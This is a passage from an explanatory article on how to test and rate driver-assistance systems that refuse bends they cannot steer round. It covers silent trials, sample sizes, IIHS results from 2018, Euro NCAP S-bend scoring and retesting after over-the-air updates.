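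Testing the forecasts without acting on them also raises an ethical problem, because the software may be highly confident that a manoeuvre will fail and still not warn the driver. This is easier to defend in cars that had no refusal function anyway, since the trial does not make them more dangerous, but it becomes harder to defend as evidence grows that the forecasts are right. A reasonable compromise is to act on the confident forecasts, which testers can check on a track, and stay silent only on the marginal ones.

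### Monitoring after release

Once refusals are enabled in customers' cars, the manufacturer can observe how ordinary drivers respond to them over months and count crashes after handover. The logs will still omit silent failures unless something other than the steering system measures the car's position, such as a second vision program run on stored video. The counterfactual problem also returns, because when a car acts on a forecast and declines a manoeuvre, the manufacturer cannot observe whether the manoeuvre would have failed.

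One remedy is for the cars to attempt a small random share of the bends they would otherwise refuse. With the error rates in the example, a million bends produce about 20,930 refusals. If the cars attempted 1% of them, they would complete about 200 and fail on 9 or 10. Multiplying by 100 gives estimates of about 20,000 false refusals and 950 necessary ones. The choice has to be random, because if the cars attempted only the bends that looked easiest, the estimate would make the system seem more cautious than it is.

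But a refused bend is about 45 times as likely as an average bend to end in failure, and people in oncoming cars have not agreed to take part in the experiment. It would be better to send trained drivers to a random selection of the bends that customers' cars refused, at quiet times and with a second person ready to intervene. The drivers may not encounter the same rain or low sun, so some refusals would remain unexplained.

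A staggered release can test the policy without deliberately attempting refused bends. The manufacturer activates the policy in a randomly chosen half of its cars and compares all crashes in the two halves, whether the car or the driver was steering. On the invented figures, with one crash per 1,000 handovers, a million bends in each half would produce about 50 crashes without the policy and 23 with it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Real crashes are presumably much rarer, so a real trial would need many more bends. The comparison would directly test the top claim of the safety case, though it would not identify the needless refusals.

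### How many bends are enough

Suppose that a manufacturer tests its system on unfinishable bends and observes no missed refusals. If the true missed-refusal rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent bends would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, that chance has to be at most 5%, which requires

n ≈ 3 / p

The last column of the table assumes that the system cannot finish 1 bend in 1,000.

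| Missed-refusal rate to rule out | Unfinishable bends needed, with no misses | Bends of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1% | about 300 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 30 million |

If the policy misses one unfinishable bend, the last requirement rises to about 47,000 such bends, or 47 million bends in all. On a road like the CV-50, with two bends per kilometre, 30 million bends would take 15 million km of driving. The formula also assumes that the bends are independent. A commuter who takes the same bend 500 times a year provides much less information than 500 different bends would.

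A silent trial of that size would include 30,000 failures. If 1 in 20 ended in a crash, as in the safety-case example, the trial would have 1,500 crashes, most of them on bends where the software had forecast failure. That is a strong reason not to rely on ordinary driving to prove a very low missed-refusal rate.

### Choosing difficult bends

Testers can drive less by choosing roads with many bends that the car cannot complete. On the CV-50, the BMW could not complete 4 of the 11 curves in one direction. On many different roads like that one, testers would need to drive about 82,500 bends, or roughly 41,000 km, to meet 30,000 that the car cannot complete. A small test fleet could cover that distance in a few months.

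The saving depends on the extra assumption that the system misses refusals at the same rate on the chosen bends as on the ones customers meet. Suppose that 90% of the unfinishable bends customers meet are too tight and the other 10% have markings hidden by low sun. A manufacturer could test 30,000 tight bends without a miss and never test one with hidden markings. If the system missed 1% of the bends with hidden markings, its overall miss rate would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate that the test appeared to rule out.

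Testers can partly correct for this by sorting bends into types, measuring the missed-refusal rate for each type and weighting it by how often customers meet that type, but they still have to know which types exist.

The missed-refusal rate also depends on how far the chosen bends exceed the car's limit. At 90 km/h, a car that can supply 1.3 m/s² of lateral acceleration can't follow a bend with a radius under about 481 m, so even simple software can refuse a 50 m hairpin. A test made up of hairpins would produce a low missed-refusal rate but leave out the bends with a radius just under 481 m, where the decision is difficult.

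### The American trials of 2018

Independent testers have mostly measured whether a system can steer round a bend, not whether it refuses in time. In 2018, IIHS tested five cars on three curves with radii of about 400 to 610 m, on open roads with no other traffic. It planned six runs per car on each curve, but a few are missing from the results.

| Car | Stayed in lane | Touched the line | Crossed the line | Disengaged |
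|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tesla Model S | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mercedes-Benz E-Class | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Volvo S90 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| BMW 5 series | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

A ranking by disengagements alone would put the Volvo level with the Model 3 in first place and the BMW last, even though the Volvo crossed the line in nearly half of its runs and the BMW did so less often. Whether the BMW's nine disengagements were safer depends on whether they happened on the straight or in mid-curve, and the published counts do not separate the two.

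The Model S results show how much the choice of road matters. The car did well on the curves, but it crossed the line in 12 of 18 runs on three hills whose crests hid the lane markings beyond them. It never disengaged on the hills and rarely warned the driver.

IIHS also recorded how often the Model 3 slowed unexpectedly, which is close to a false-refusal rate for braking. It did so 12 times in 180 miles, or about once every 15 miles, and seven of those times coincided with tree shadows on the road.

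These cars and their software are old, so the results can't be used to predict how a car bought in 2026 would perform. Tests still need to record lane crossings and disengagements separately.

### Euro NCAP's S-bend

Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that tests new cars and publishes star ratings, describes the current European steering test in *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026). The car drives through an S-bend with cruise control set to 60, 80, 100 and 130 km/h, while the test driver tries not to influence the steering. The first turn has a radius of 787 m and the second 374 m. The table gives the greatest lateral acceleration each turn requires on a flat surface if the car does not slow down.

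| Speed | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 0.4 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |
| 80 km/h | 0.6 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| 100 km/h | 1.0 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| 130 km/h | 1.7 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |

The fastest run requires more than the usual UN limit of 3 m/s² on lateral acceleration, but the tightest part of the second turn is only 5 m long, so a system held to that limit would fall short for about 0.4 s and drift a few centimetres. A shortfall matters much more on the bend with a 250 m radius because it can last longer. If that bend is 200 m long, a car at 90 km/h has to sustain 2.5 m/s² for 8 s, so a car can pass the S-bend at every speed and still fail on the longer bend.

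At each speed, a car earns one point for staying in its lane throughout. It earns half a point if it crosses a line in or after the second turn but then heads back towards the lane or runs parallel to it, as long as at least one tyre stays in the lane. The car may slow down, and the test driver may not override the slowing. If the car slows only for bends on its map, the manufacturer can nominate a mapped location to prove that the slowing works.

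The scoring therefore gives full marks to a car that refuses by slowing down and then gets round. A car that refuses by handing back control on the straight, with ten seconds' notice, would presumably earn nothing, because the test driver is not supposed to steer. A car that starts the second turn, runs over the line and recovers earns half a point, so failing to refuse can score better than a timely handover. This is defensible in a test of steering ability, but it gives manufacturers no reason to improve their warnings.

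A separate item awards 0.2 points to cars that slow for curves so that lateral acceleration stays below 3.5 m/s², with a tolerance of 0.5 m/s². The 250 m radius bend requires 2.5 m/s² at 90 km/h, so a car that can supply only 1.3 m/s² could satisfy this item without slowing there.

Lane changes get even less scrutiny. A car earns a point for having a function that changes lanes when the driver starts or confirms the manoeuvre, whether or not the function refuses unsafe lane changes.

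### Does anyone score the timing?

The S-bend results also count towards a separate grade for driver assistance, described in Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026). Of the 100 points for driver engagement, a car can earn 2.5 for alerting the driver with a sound or vibration when assistance drops. The listed causes of such a drop are bad conditions and blocked or failed sensors, but not a bend that is too tight. Neither this item nor the S-bend test awards points for how early the warning comes.

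Where the grade sets a time limit for withdrawing assistance, the limit is generous. Testers cover a sensor while the system is running, and the car earns most of the points if the system cancels within two minutes. At 90 km/h, the car travels 3 km in that time, or about six bends on a road like the CV-50. The limit may be suitable for dirt that builds up slowly on a radar, but it is too long for glare at the entrance to a bend.

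The nearest thing to a score for timeliness is a roundabout rule in the star-rating protocol, which gives a car 0.2 points if it shows the roundabout and slows to 50 km/h or less by 25 m before it. The speed and distance are in square brackets, which usually means they are provisional. A similar rule for bends would be easy to write. It could require a car either to slow to a speed it can manage before the bend or to request a takeover at least 10 s before it, and testers could check both with a stopwatch and a map.

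### What the published grades show

Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) gives results for nine cars under an earlier protocol. Four got the top grade, Very Good. The Mazda CX-80 and Xpeng G9 were graded Good, and the Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 and MG ZS were graded Moderate.

The Tesla's result shows that a buyer can learn little from a grade about how a car handles bends. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) reports that the car stayed in its lane in the S-bend at 80, 100 and 120 km/h, slowed for upcoming curves and received full marks for steering. It scored 96 out of 100 for vehicle assistance but 31 for driver engagement, partly because its steering resisted the driver's input and then disengaged. Euro NCAP counts only the lower score towards the grade, so that a car that does more of the driving must also keep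 its driver more involved.

The same sheet warns that faded markings, roadworks or a tunnel exit may cause assistance to stop suddenly. The S-bend has complete markings, so a full score there provides no evidence about how the car behaves in those conditions.

Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) reports that the BMW iX3 and Zeekr 7GT were the first cars rated under the 2026 star-rating protocols. Both got five stars. The stars also cover crash protection and much else, so they are an even weaker guide to whether a car refuses bends in time.

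### Retesting after an update

If a software update raises the lateral acceleration the system can supply from 1.3 to 2.0 m/s², its speed limit in the 250 m bend rises from 65 to 80 km/h. If the forecasting software still uses the old figure, the car will needlessly refuse the bend between those speeds. The reverse change, without a corrected forecast, would be worse, because the car would enter the bend at speeds between 65 and 80 km/h and be unable to complete it.

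How much testing the manufacturer has to repeat depends on what changed. A new warning sound does not change the forecasts but requires new tests with drivers. A higher torque cap requires track runs to find the new limit. A retrained vision network may make new mistakes anywhere, so old results about the camera provide little evidence of how it will perform.

The manufacturer can start by replaying its whole archive through the old and new versions and examining each bend where their decisions differ. That may leave a few hundred bends to investigate instead of several million. But the two versions can make the same decision about a bend that only one of them could finish, so the manufacturer also needs fresh track runs and a silent trial of the new version.

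Frequent software updates make it hard to sustain the statistical claims that need the most data. If each car meets 300 bends a month, a fleet of 100,000 would encounter 30 million bends in one month. A fleet of 1,000 would need more than eight years to encounter as many, and its software would change many times before then. A small manufacturer will have to rely on focused tests and claim a higher missed-refusal rate.

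Consumer grades go out of date in the same way. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S* (2025) notes that the programme tested the latest Autopilot version available and that Tesla can change the system remotely. In an earlier round, Thatcham Research, a British car-safety centre, announced that over-the-air updates would improve the Polestar 2's 50% score for vehicle assistance. The published score was therefore due to become obsolete even for existing cars.
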